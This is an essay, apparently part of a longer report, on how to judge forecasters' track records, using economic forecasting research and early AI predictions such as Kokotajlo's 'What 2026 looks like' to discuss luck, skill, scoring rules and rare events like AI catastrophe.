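Economists call the roughly 20 years before 2007 the Great Moderation because the US economy was so calm. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, compares forecasts by his colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York with the outcomes. In October 2007 they forecast growth of 2.6% for 2008. Based on forecast errors from the calm years, the outcome had a 70% chance of being within 1.3 percentage points of that. The economy shrank by 3.3%, according to the estimate available in 2011, so the forecast was 5.9 points too high. In April 2008, with the recession already under way, their forecast of the unemployment rate at the end of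 2009 was 4.4 points too low, when a typical error would have been under 0.7. Until the autumn of 2008, they put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one at no more than 15%.

Part of the problem was that forecasters judged the size of possible errors from the calm period. Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, set out to measure how much this contributed to making the recession look nearly impossible. Potter thinks the biggest failure was complacency after years of apparently easy stability. He also lists more specific mistakes, such as paying too little attention to new kinds of mortgage and to how a financial crisis could harm the rest of the economy.

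The forecasts made after the crisis had begun are harder to excuse. The trade magazine Financial Advisor reports an analysis by Lansing and Pyle of Federal Reserve policymakers' growth projections. The policymakers did not anticipate the recession, then underestimated its depth, and then consistently expected a faster recovery than the one that started in June 2009. They repeatedly made the mean-reverting forecaster's error of expecting growth to return quickly to its old rate.

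Other forecasters predicted the recovery better. *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the bank's own economic model was about as accurate as private forecasters in those years and quite a bit more accurate on growth than the policymakers' median projection. But the forecasters who did best in the crisis did not always do best in the recovery. Rossi finds that central banks underestimated the recession less than private forecasters did, then overestimated the recovery more.

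### Inflation from 2021 to 2023

In *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) examine the inflation forecasts of their employer, the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Between 2010 and 2019, the average error worldwide was −0.1 percentage points, so the forecasts were slightly too high. In 2021, inflation was 1.7 points higher than the IMF had forecast that January. For 2022 the gap was 3.2 points, but this compares the IMF's January forecast with its revised October forecast, because final data were not yet out.

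The IMF repeatedly raised its inflation forecasts, but inflation kept exceeding them. Koch and Noureldin found that the revisions were too small given the new information, which they call oversmoothing. Countries with more sluggish forecasts tended to have larger errors. The IMF did raise its US forecast sharply in January 2022, after core inflation (which excludes food and energy prices) had been high for several months. The United States was one of only two major economies or regions in their comparison with a smaller error in 2022 than in 2021.

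Slow updating does not explain all of the 2022 error, because Russia invaded Ukraine in February and energy and food prices rose further. The 2021 error was also partly foreseeable. Among advanced economies, the IMF underestimated core inflation more where governments had announced larger pandemic spending packages in 2020, and forecasters could have looked up those announcements. Koch and Noureldin treat this as only a hint, because the pattern depends on Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States.

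Forecasters then went from underestimating inflation to overestimating it. The economist Rahbari (2024), in *Why have inflation forecasts been so wrong?*, points out that they lowered their predictions almost as fast as they had raised them. According to the version of the article published in Addis Fortune, Federal Reserve policymakers projected in June 2023 that core inflation in the last quarter of that year would be between 3.6% and 4.5%, with a median projection of 3.9%. It was 3.2%, lower than any of them had projected.

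Adapting quickly is a mistake if the change turns out to be temporary. Anyone who decided in 2022 that high inflation was permanent would have done badly in 2023. In the growth example, if the jump to 5% had lasted one year, the no-change forecast for the following year would have been 3 points too high, and the mean-reverting forecast only 1.5.

### Failing to foresee and failing to adapt

A forecaster can fail to foresee a break, or fail to adapt once there is evidence of it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the break, missing it reveals little about skill, because good and bad forecasters all miss it. A long run of errors in the same direction afterwards is more informative, since by then everyone can see that something has changed.

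How long a forecaster should take to adapt depends on how noisy the data are. In the growth example, suppose a careful forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance each year that average growth will move permanently from 2% to 5%. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, a year of 5% growth is about 90 times as likely if the average has moved as if it hasn't. After one such year, she should think it about 65% likely that the average has moved, and her best forecast is around 4%. After two such years, she should be over 99% sure that it has moved. The mean-reverting forecast of 3.5% is defensible in the second year after the break but not in the third. If the standard deviation were three points, she would need about six years of 5% growth before a break became more likely than not, so several years of similar errors would be weak evidence against her.

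Official statistics add to the delay. Potter, replying to readers of his article, noted that early estimates showed only a mild fall in US output in 2008, and that revisions over the next three years brought the figure to −3.3%. Forecasters in early 2009 could not have reacted to the revised figure, which was not yet available. Unemployment figures are rarely revised, so they are a fairer basis for judging which forecasters adapted.

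Evaluators can also be too quick to call a break unforeseeable. In the 2019 speech *Models only get you so far*, Potter said that many signals of the recession were available before 2008. Even forecasters who could not have predicted its date could have given it a higher probability, or widened their ranges to allow for conditions unlike those of the calm years. A forecaster who did neither made a mistake, though one missed recession is little evidence of how often that person makes such mistakes.

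There is some evidence that people adapt better than simple models. Clements compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a basic statistical model that he re-estimated each quarter on data going back to 1947. Between 1981 and 2008, the median forecaster's expectation of inflation a year ahead fell from about 8% to about 2%, while the model's changed little. When forecasters made unusually large changes to their year-ahead expectations, their predictions for the current quarter tended to become more accurate relative to the model's. This held for five of the seven quantities he studied, including unemployment and consumption, but not for consumer prices or short-term interest rates. The gains rarely lasted beyond that first quarter, and the forecasters had more recent information than the model did, so this is modest evidence that forecasters can recognise breaks.

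All of these ways of judging adaptation need repeated outcomes, which are available every quarter for inflation and growth but would not be for an AI catastrophe. We can judge how well forecasters adapt only from their forecasts of more frequent events, such as improvements in AI systems, and a forecaster who revises those quickly may still be slow to revise an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

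## Do the best economic forecasters stay the best when conditions change?

Central banks have surveyed professional forecasters every quarter for decades, so researchers can follow individual forecasters through calm years and crises. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether any of these forecasters are reliably better than the rest. The latest work suggests that some are, but that a forecaster's rank depends on how hard the period was to forecast.

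### Skill or luck?

In 1987 the economist Herman Stekler ranked 24 organisations by the accuracy of their forecasts from 1977 to 1982 and concluded that some were better than others. Three years later Roy Batchelor found a mistake in Stekler's formula. With the correct formula, luck could explain the differences.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010) returned to the question with far more data in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*. They used forecasts of output and inflation that 309 people gave to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009. The average person stayed for about 20 quarters, and many answered only a few times, so the researchers measured relative accuracy by dividing each person's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who forecast the same quarter. An average performance scores 1, and someone whose squared error is 2 when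 the average is 8 scores 0.25.

To find out how much luck could explain, they randomly reassigned each quarter's actual forecasts among the people who took part, then recalculated everyone's score. They did this 1,000 times. If the best real forecaster's score is similar to the best scores in the reshuffled data, luck alone could explain it.

Most of the top scores were consistent with luck. For current-quarter output, for example, the forecaster at the top 5% mark scored 0.249, and in 90% of the reshuffles the score at that mark was between 0.156 and 0.326. When D'Agostino and colleagues kept only people with at least ten forecasts, the best forecaster was slightly better than luck would explain in two of the four series. The worst scores were much further from what luck would produce. The worst forecaster of current-quarter output scored 6.7, while only 5% of the reshuffles gave a worst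 score above 3.4. After the researchers removed the worst fifth, the remaining forecasters differed by about as much as equally skilled people would. The researchers suspect that some of the very poor forecasters did not take the survey seriously. The pattern was similar before and after 1985, when the US economy became calmer.

Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, adapted the test to the European Central Bank's survey and found that hardly anyone was significantly better or worse than their peers in data from 1999 to 2018, so there wasn't even a clear group of poor forecasters. But a moderate difference in skill would be hard to detect because each test used so few forecasts per person. People forecast a year ahead every quarter, so one surprise can spoil several forecasts in a row. Meyler avoided counting the same surprise more than once by comparing only surveys four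 quarters apart. That left at most 20 forecasts per person in each test, and usually fewer, as Rich and Tracy (2021) point out in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*.

The result also depends on what people forecast. In *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, Clements (2020) ran the reshuffling test on the probabilities that participants in the US survey gave to different ranges of growth and inflation. This time, some people were better than others by more than chance would explain. Clements suggests that newcomers may do worse because the task is harder than naming a single number. Many forecasters also give single numbers in their ordinary work and can see other people's in the news, which makes it difficult to be more accurate than the rest.

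Dividing by the average error limits how much credit a forecaster can get for being right in a crisis. A perfect forecast scores 0 and an average one scores 1, so a forecaster can beat the average by at most one point in any quarter, even if everyone else is disastrously wrong. A forecaster can fall much further behind the average by missing in an easy quarter. If one of 40 forecasters makes a large error while the rest are almost exactly right, that person scores nearly 40. One long-serving forecaster in Clements's data scored 0.00 for inflation in 18 of 29 years and 6.22 in 2004. The 2004 score makes up more than two-fifths of the forecaster's total.

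Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, objected to the reshuffling. Forecasters tend to be too high or too low together, and their errors in one quarter are often related to their errors in the next. Reshuffling each quarter's forecasts independently breaks these links. Hounyo and Lahiri used a simulation method that preserves them, and found convincing evidence of lasting differences between forecasters in the same US survey.

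In *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a later version of their paper, Rich and Tracy (2024) applied this method to the European survey and rejected equal ability at every level, from the best forecaster to the worst. On growth a year ahead, the median forecaster scored 0.995, better than the simulated range for the median of 1.76 to 2.59, and even the worst forecaster did better than the simulated worst. This is odd because the scores are relative to the group's own average, so forecasters can't all be better than their peers. The test is therefore decent evidence that the forecasters are not interchangeable, but poor evidence about which of them are good.

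### Calm periods and volatile periods

Rich and Tracy's main contribution in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2026) was to let a forecaster's relative accuracy change with the difficulty of the period. They used European surveys from 1999 to 2018, in which people forecast growth, inflation and unemployment one and two years ahead. They kept only forecasters with at least 50 forecasts in a series, which left 21 to 34 people per series.

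For each survey they calculated the average size of everyone's errors, here called A. It is small in calm periods and large in volatile ones. They then fitted a straight line to each person's errors:

error = α + λ × A + luck

The slope, λ (lambda), is how much a forecaster's error grows when the average error grows by one point. The intercept, α (alpha), is the part of the error that does not depend on difficulty. An average forecaster has an α of 0 and a λ of 1.

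Suppose one forecaster has an α of −0.3 and a λ of 1.4, and another has an α of 0.3 and a λ of 0.6. The table gives the error we should expect from each, in percentage points.

| Average error (A) | Calm-period forecaster (α = −0.3, λ = 1.4) | Volatile-period forecaster (α = 0.3, λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

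The two are equal when 0.3 + 0.6A = −0.3 + 1.4A, which gives A = 0.75. Above that, the volatile-period forecaster is ahead.

Which of the two has the better track record depends on how many of the surveys fall in volatile periods. Suppose both take part in 20 surveys, 16 calm ones with an average error of 0.5 and four volatile ones with an average error of 1.5. The calm-period forecaster then has the lower mean error, 0.68 against 0.72. If six of the 20 surveys are volatile, the volatile-period forecaster has the lower mean error, 0.78 against 0.82, although neither forecaster's skill has changed.

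A forecaster with a negative α and a λ below 1 would be better than average in all conditions, and one with a positive α and a λ above 1 would always be worse. Rich and Tracy found few of either kind. Most forecasters were better than average only in calm periods or only in volatile ones, in roughly equal numbers. Rich and Tracy compared a calm-period forecaster of year-ahead growth with a volatile-period one. The two forecasters' lines crossed at an average error of 0.83 points, and the calm-period forecaster was ahead in the 59% of surveys that were easier than that. A third forecaster, who was consistently better than average, was behind the calm-period forecaster only in the easiest 29% of surveys and behind the volatile-period forecaster only in the hardest 10%.

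Rich and Tracy also used the fitted lines to rank all 33 forecasters of year-ahead growth at different levels of difficulty. Here are six of them:

| Forecaster | Rank at A = 0.25 | At A = 0.5 | At A = 1 | At A = 1.5 | At A = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 37 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| No. 39 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 24 |
| No. 22 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| No. 94 | 29 | 22 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| No. 52 | 30 | 28 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
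| No. 36 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 30 |

Most forecasters' ranks changed, and they changed more when the conditions differed more. The rankings at average errors of 0.5 and 1.5, both fairly common, have a correlation of about 0.65, and four of the top ten stay there. The rankings at 0.25 and 6 have a correlation of about −0.17, so a forecaster's rank in the calmest conditions is almost no help in predicting their rank in the worst. However, only a tenth of surveys had average errors above about 1.45, and the largest errors on growth came around the global financial crisis. The rankings for extreme conditions therefore rely on very few quarters, and perhaps on one good or bad judgement about a single crisis.

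### How real are the two camps?

Some of this pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good. A few unlucky misses in volatile quarters can make someone's fitted line too steep, which also lowers its intercept because the line must still pass through the middle of the data. That person then looks like a calm-period forecaster, while someone who was lucky in the same quarters looks like a volatile-period forecaster. Rich and Tracy's statistical tests allow for such errors and still rejected equal slopes in 11 of 12 sets of forecasts (the exception was single-number forecasts of inflation a year ahead). So some of the differences are probably real, but the fitted lines are likely to exaggerate them.

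A constant bias can produce the same pattern. Suppose growth is either 1.5% or 2.5% in normal years and −3% in a recession. Most forecasters always predict 2%, and one pessimist always predicts 1%. In normal years the typical error is 0.5 points and hers averages 1. In the recession the typical error is 5 and hers is 4. A line through these points gives her an α and a λ of about 0.67 each, which makes her a volatile-period forecaster, even though she never changes her forecast. If the surprise had been a boom with 7% growth, her error would have been 6 points and everyone else's 5. Rich and Tracy's model doesn't account for the direction of errors, so it can't separate forecasters who recognise a change from those whose usual bias happened to suit it.

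If the camps reflect something lasting about people, forecasters should tend to be in the same camp for growth, inflation and unemployment. Rich and Tracy tested this with the 23 people who took part in all six series. They simulated each person's α and λ many times, to allow for uncertainty in the estimates, and counted how often the results fell into that person's most common camp. For single-number forecasts, only about a third of people were in one camp more than half the time. For density forecasts, in which people give probabilities to a set of ranges, 19 of the 23 were in one camp more than half the time, including two who were almost always in the same camp.

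Half the time is a low standard when most people fall into only two of the four possible groups. If a coin toss put each person in one of those two groups for each series, as many as 16 of the 23 people could meet that standard by luck. All six series also cover the same financial crisis, so one correct judgement in 2008 could have helped a forecaster with all three quantities. The evidence that people who forecast one quantity well in volatile periods also forecast the others well in such periods is therefore suggestive at best.

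To compare overall accuracy, Rich and Tracy calculated how far each forecaster's errors were above or below the group's average in each series, then correlated the results between series. The correlations were typically between 0.2 and 0.4 for single-number forecasts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for density forecasts. Correlations were generally higher for the same quantity at two horizons than for two different quantities at the same horizon. On single-number forecasts a year ahead, people who did well on growth tended to do well on unemployment too, but slightly worse than others on inflation.

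It is not clear why density forecasts carry over so much better, but it may be because they depend more on habits. Earlier research on the European survey found that participants' ranges were generally too narrow, and a forecaster with that habit would score worse on every quantity. Knowing a lot about wages and prices, however, may not help much with forecasting growth. If this explanation is right, skill at judging uncertainty may transfer to a new subject more easily than skill at predicting what will happen.

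The more accurate forecasters do not seem to have had better private information. If they had, we would expect people whose forecasts were further from the average to be more accurate. Rich and Tracy found that these people tended to be less accurate, as earlier work had found for the US survey. Unusual forecasts can still be right, but in these surveys they were not a sign of skill.

### Hardly anyone beats the average forecast

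Rich and Tracy compared each person's errors with the average size of everyone's errors. The average forecast is harder to beat. If one person expects growth of 1%, another expects 3% and the outcome is 2%, each is off by one percentage point, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right. A forecaster can therefore be more accurate than nearly all of her colleagues and still be less accurate than the average of their forecasts.

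Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020), in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, looked for people who could beat that average. They used a Bloomberg survey in which hundreds of firms forecast 14 US statistics, such as new jobs, house sales and consumer prices. Most of the series started between 1997 and 2005, and all of them ended in 2019. The researchers distinguished three ways of being good:

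- A specialist is better than the average forecast on one statistic or on a group of related ones.
- A generalist is better across many statistics taken together, without necessarily winning on each.
- A forecaster with event-specific skill is better across many statistics during one short period, such as a financial crisis.

Event-specific skill is the hardest to establish, because one good guess about the whole economy raises a forecaster's accuracy on jobs, output and house sales together. Qu and colleagues designed a test to separate this shared accuracy from accuracy specific to each statistic.

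With enough comparisons, some forecasters will look skilled by luck. Qu and colleagues made 1,001 comparisons between a firm and the average forecast on 11 monthly statistics. At the usual standard of significance, a firm that is exactly as good as the average has a 5% chance of appearing better. If every firm were that good, about 50 comparisons would favour the firm by luck. Only 20 did, while 330 favoured the average.

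To correct for the number of comparisons, Qu and colleagues simulated how good the luckiest of 1,001 results would look if no firm had an advantage, and counted only firms that did better. One firm passed, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, for its forecasts of the number of jobs, but it had submitted forecasts only during 2005. When the researchers required at least 25 forecasts, no firm passed.

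No firm beat the average forecast on any group of related statistics either, whether inflation, housing, growth, jobs or interest rates. In the generalist test, none of the 121 firms beat the average across all statistics, and 36 were significantly worse. In the test for event-specific skill, at least one firm beat the average in three of 17 years. After correcting for the number of years tested, two cases remained, Commerzbank in 2018 and JP Morgan in 2019. Neither was during the financial crisis, when we might most expect a firm to stand out.

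The same corrected tests found 49 firms that forecast at least one statistic better than a simple formula based on that statistic's own past, so these results don't mean that economists can't forecast. They also don't prove that nobody can beat the average. The correction cut the number of firms that were significantly worse than the average from 330 to six, and many of the firms it removed probably were worse. Tests this strict could therefore also miss some firms that are better than the average.

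Qu and colleagues also used very short-term forecasts, which firms made seven to ten days before each statistic came out. By then, most of the relevant information was public and no firm had room to do much better than the rest. The researchers still advise decision-makers to prefer the average forecast, where possible, to any one person's, even if that person has a good record.

### What carries over to forecasts of AI

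The forecaster who ranks first over a whole period may not be the best guide to the next one. It would be more useful to score AI forecasters on the questions that surprised everybody separately from the questions that most people got right. A forecaster who is mediocre overall but loses less accuracy than others in surprising periods could be the better guide to a period of rapid change. But someone who always expects fast progress would have the same record if all the surprises were in that direction. To rule this out, we would need to check whether the forecaster also did well when progress was slower than expected.

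There is not yet enough data to fit such lines reliably. Rich and Tracy required 50 forecasts per person, spread over nearly 20 years. The XPT has 38 questions with known answers, and its participants forecast all of them over a few months in 2022. Anyone who foresaw the rapid progress in language models would have done well on several of those questions at once, and that success would be closer to event-specific skill than to a long record.

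The problem of many comparisons is worse for AI than for the Bloomberg survey, because nobody keeps a full list of AI predictions. Qu and colleagues could count their 1,001 comparisons and correct for them. People who cite a remarkable old prediction about AI have usually found it among an unknown number of forgotten ones, so we can't tell how impressive the best prediction would look by luck alone.

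The case for the average forecast may be weaker for AI. Qu and colleagues think their forecasters had similar data and used similar methods. Staff at AI companies can see models that the public can't, which could give some of them an advantage on questions about the next year. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from person to person. In most quarters of the US survey, nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, so the average was wrong too, as usually happens when nobody foresees a location shift.

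The biggest difference is what counts as a volatile period. Rich and Tracy call a period volatile when the average error is large, whatever the cause. Their forecasters went through a financial crisis and a debt crisis, but they were forecasting the same three quantities throughout, in economies that had been through recessions before. A person could learn from one downturn how to forecast the next. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI systems that can do most human work, and there is no reason to expect a line fitted to someone's errors in past recessions to have the same slope for forecasts about such systems.

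## What does calling or missing a rare event show about a forecaster?

People read too much into forecasters' track records on rare events. After a financial crash, they look for whoever predicted it and treat that person as a guide to the next one. In calm years, they tend to trust forecasters who keep saying that nothing dramatic will happen, since those forecasters have been right so far.

### Calling a surprise

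In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. In their model, extreme events are very rare, so forecasters who take all the available information into account, including that rarity, seldom predict one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang thinks that people who overreact to signals predict extreme events more often, so they are more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

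In a hypothetical run of 100 quarters, inflation jumps in ten and is normal in the other 90. A warning sign appears before eight of the jumps and before 24 of the normal quarters. A bold forecaster predicts a jump every time she sees the sign. A careful forecaster knows that three out of four warnings are false, so he predicts a jump only when the sign is unusually strong, which happens before two jumps and one normal quarter.

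| Forecaster | Jumps called | False alarms | Jumps missed | Quarters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Always says "normal" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If half of all forecasters are bold and half are careful, about four-fifths of those who predicted any particular jump will be bold, even though bold forecasters are wrong nearly three times as often as careful ones.

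Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, says that the analyst who called the most unusual outcomes, six, had by far the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed the outcomes by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. In the experiments, too, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors. Denrell describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans producer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

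The markets blog Daily Speculations objects that the survey data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It also objects to the measure, which counts how often a forecaster was more than 20% above or below the average prediction when the outcome was extreme too. This measure had a correlation of 0.53 with the forecaster's average error, and the blog argues that some such correlation is bound to appear by chance. That is probably right, since anyone who often strays far from the average will hit some extremes and also make large errors. But for the same reason, people who choose forecasters by their famous hits are likely to choose ones who make large errors. The short period is a more serious weakness, because a few surprises could account for much of the result.

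Denrell's further claim that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is too strong as a general rule. A forecaster with a better warning sign, one that appeared before eight jumps and only two normal quarters, would call as many jumps as the bold forecaster but be wrong in only four quarters out of 100. Their hits would look the same, so we would need to count false alarms to tell them apart.

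The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. Econlib, an economics website, quotes the journalist Joe Keohane on two of Roubini's later forecasts. In January 2009, Roubini said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it finished the year just under $80. In March, he said the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. Both forecasts were too pessimistic, as we would expect if a lasting pessimistic bias had helped him predict the crisis, but two misses are too few to prove it.

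Judging forecasters only after disasters can favour a deliberately bad forecast. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero. One imaginary forecaster used all the information available in advance. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times the other forecaster's over all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

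Grouping cases by outcome can also be unfair to people who miss a disaster. Lerch and colleagues recall that an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015. Even a seismologist with an excellent model would probably have called a deadly earthquake that week unlikely. Grouping cases by forecast, as a calibration check does, is fairer.

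### When only the extremes matter

Denrell and Fang's result is about average accuracy over all rounds, which is not always what a decision-maker needs. In the inflation example, suppose the loss is 1 unit from preparing for a jump that never comes and *c* units from failing to prepare for one that does. The total loss is 24 + 2*c* from following the bold forecaster and 1 + 8*c* from following the careful one, so the bold forecaster is the better guide whenever *c* is above about 3.8. An AI catastrophe would do vastly more harm than most precautions, so someone with a poor average record could still be worth listening to.

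This advantage mostly disappears if the forecasters give probabilities. The careful forecaster could report a 67% chance of a jump after a strong warning, 21% after an ordinary one and 3% after none. Someone who badly needs to avoid surprises could prepare whenever the forecast is at least 21% and be ready for the same eight jumps, while someone who can tolerate surprises could wait for 67%. The bold forecaster's yes-or-no calls don't allow that choice. They also can't express that a danger is unlikely but still worth preparing for, which is how most forecasters who worry about AI describe the danger from it.

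### Predicting calm

Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. If that is the chance each year, the average wait is 50 years. Until the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who correctly says 2% every year will have a worse record than one who says almost 0%.

The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave an outcome divided by the probability another gave it. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% each year and another puts it at 2%, ten quiet years in a row have a probability of 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, on the lower forecast and 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, on the higher one. The quiet decade favours the 0.1% forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.2. If you began with equal confidence in the two, you should now be about 55% confident in the 0.1% forecaster. A catastrophe in the eleventh year would favour the 2% forecaster by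 0.02 / 0.001 = 20, which should raise your confidence in that forecaster to about 94%. It would take about 156 quiet years to favour the 0.1% forecaster as strongly as one catastrophe favours the 2% forecaster.

Quiet years are better evidence against people who expected disaster soon. Someone who said 20% every year gave a quiet decade only an 11% chance, so such a decade favours the 2% forecaster by more than seven to one. The whole record also counts against a forecaster who always says 90%. The year of the catastrophe favours her over the 2% forecaster by 45 to one, but that year and the ten quiet years together favour the 2% forecaster by about 180 million to one.

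These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same, which few people believe about AI. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to come from systems more capable than those of the past. If two forecasters agreed that the danger was negligible until 2026 and disagree only about later years, the quiet years up to 2026 have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence about which forecaster is right.

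The choice of scoring rule also affects how much one catastrophe changes a record:

| Score | 0.1% forecaster | 2% forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, quiet year | 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Brier, catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.038 |
| Log, quiet year | −0.001 | −0.020 | 0.019 |
| Log, catastrophe | −6.91 | −3.91 | 3.00 |

An ordinary election question can easily produce a larger Brier gap than the catastrophe does. The catastrophe's log gap is much wider than its Brier gap because the log gap depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

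The Brier score favours whichever forecast is closer to the true chance in percentage points, and this can be a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening each day, for which one forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. If the event happens on ten days out of 100, their squared errors add up to 10 and 11.25, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from a similar case that the Brier score "cannot be trusted" to choose between two forecasts. The log score would rank the 0% forecaster last, with a score of minus infinity.

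Some forecasters consider the log score's infinite penalty excessive, since one careless forecast of zero can outweigh any number of good forecasts. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) acknowledges the criticism but finds that the log score identifies overconfident forecasts well. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends choosing a score to fit its purpose. The log score may suit an alarm system in which overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. By that standard the log score is the better choice for AI catastrophe, but it can't do much to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones while no catastrophe has happened.

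### Early callers of scaling

Before 2020, forecasters who expected no dramatic change in AI had usually been right. If one forecaster gave a sudden leap in capabilities a 1% chance each year and another gave it 5%, ten years without a leap would favour the first by 1.5 to one, and a leap in the eleventh year would favour the second by five to one. The sceptics' long run of success was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. But the people who expected rapid progress may have been bold rather than well informed.

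Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the best-documented cases. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become powerful enough to take control from humanity. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous years had come true. He expected language models to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" while working out an answer, and then to work in groups that he called bureaucracies. All of this happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions. For example, he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022.

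*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 more systematically. Its yearly counts add up to 19 claims right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share that were completely right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. The claims also can't be given a Brier or log score, because Kokotajlo was writing a plausible story and did not attach a probability to each one.

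We can start to tell insight from luck by counting how many separate things a forecaster got right. Suppose one person in 2021 gave a 90% chance that larger language models would become widely useful, and another gave 20%. If ten further predictions follow from that one, all ten coming true favours the optimist by 4.5 to one, the same as a single hit. If the ten were independent and the two people had disagreed as much about each, the ratio would be about 3.4 million to one. Kokotajlo's successes are somewhere in between. The excitement about AI, the companies' revenue and the size of training runs all depended partly on scaling continuing to work. His prediction of chip export controls needed a separate judgement about politics, but so did some of his misses.

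A single correct-looking prediction is much weaker evidence. Interviewed in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as one of the people who were most right about AI. In the 2000s, Legg predicted human-level AI by the late 2020s. That is one prediction, picked in hindsight from an unknown number of others, and its deadline has not passed.

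It also matters whether the misses are still on record. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu found that poor forecasters often used a few accurate-sounding predictions to sell their next ones and rarely examined their errors. Kokotajlo's essay is still public, so anyone can grade it. He wrote in it that he expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged future critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021. The challenge is fair because the essay's accuracy is best judged against what other people expected then.

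Kokotajlo has also published the misses in his later work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. With data up to July 2026, they raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%. The grader of his 2021 essay, by contrast, thought it had underestimated AI's capabilities. Errors in both directions make it less likely that Kokotajlo always expects fast progress and happened to live through a fast period, though two scenarios are a small sample.

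The most informative check may be whether the forecaster's reasons also came true. Sohn's forecast of national inflation was right, but his jeans were a weak reason for it. Kokotajlo told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step was for the existing technology. The steps then came in roughly the order he gave, which is good evidence of insight, but he thinks that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He was also right about the result for AI agents, but he expected developers to get there by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, and they used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead.

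His reasoning worked less well outside the technology. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological systems, and enough new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024. He now accepts that he was basically wrong about propaganda and overestimated how fast factories would open. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the technical forecasts held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *AI 2027* contained a similar miss. In its scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently.

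Nardo argues that forecasters like Kokotajlo built their reputations when the future of AI depended mostly on technical progress, and that politics, economics and culture now matter more. This is a reason to give Kokotajlo's views more weight on what AI systems will be able to do next than on how governments and the public will respond. He did, however, correctly predict one political event, the export controls, though they came sooner than he expected.

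## How accurate have forecasts of AI been in each period?

Since August 2021, when Kokotajlo published his essay, researchers have run several contests and surveys in which many people forecast the same AI questions, usually with probabilities. Nearly everyone in the early ones underestimated how fast language models would improve, while errors in the later ones depended much more on the forecaster and the question.

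### Benchmark contests, 2021–2023

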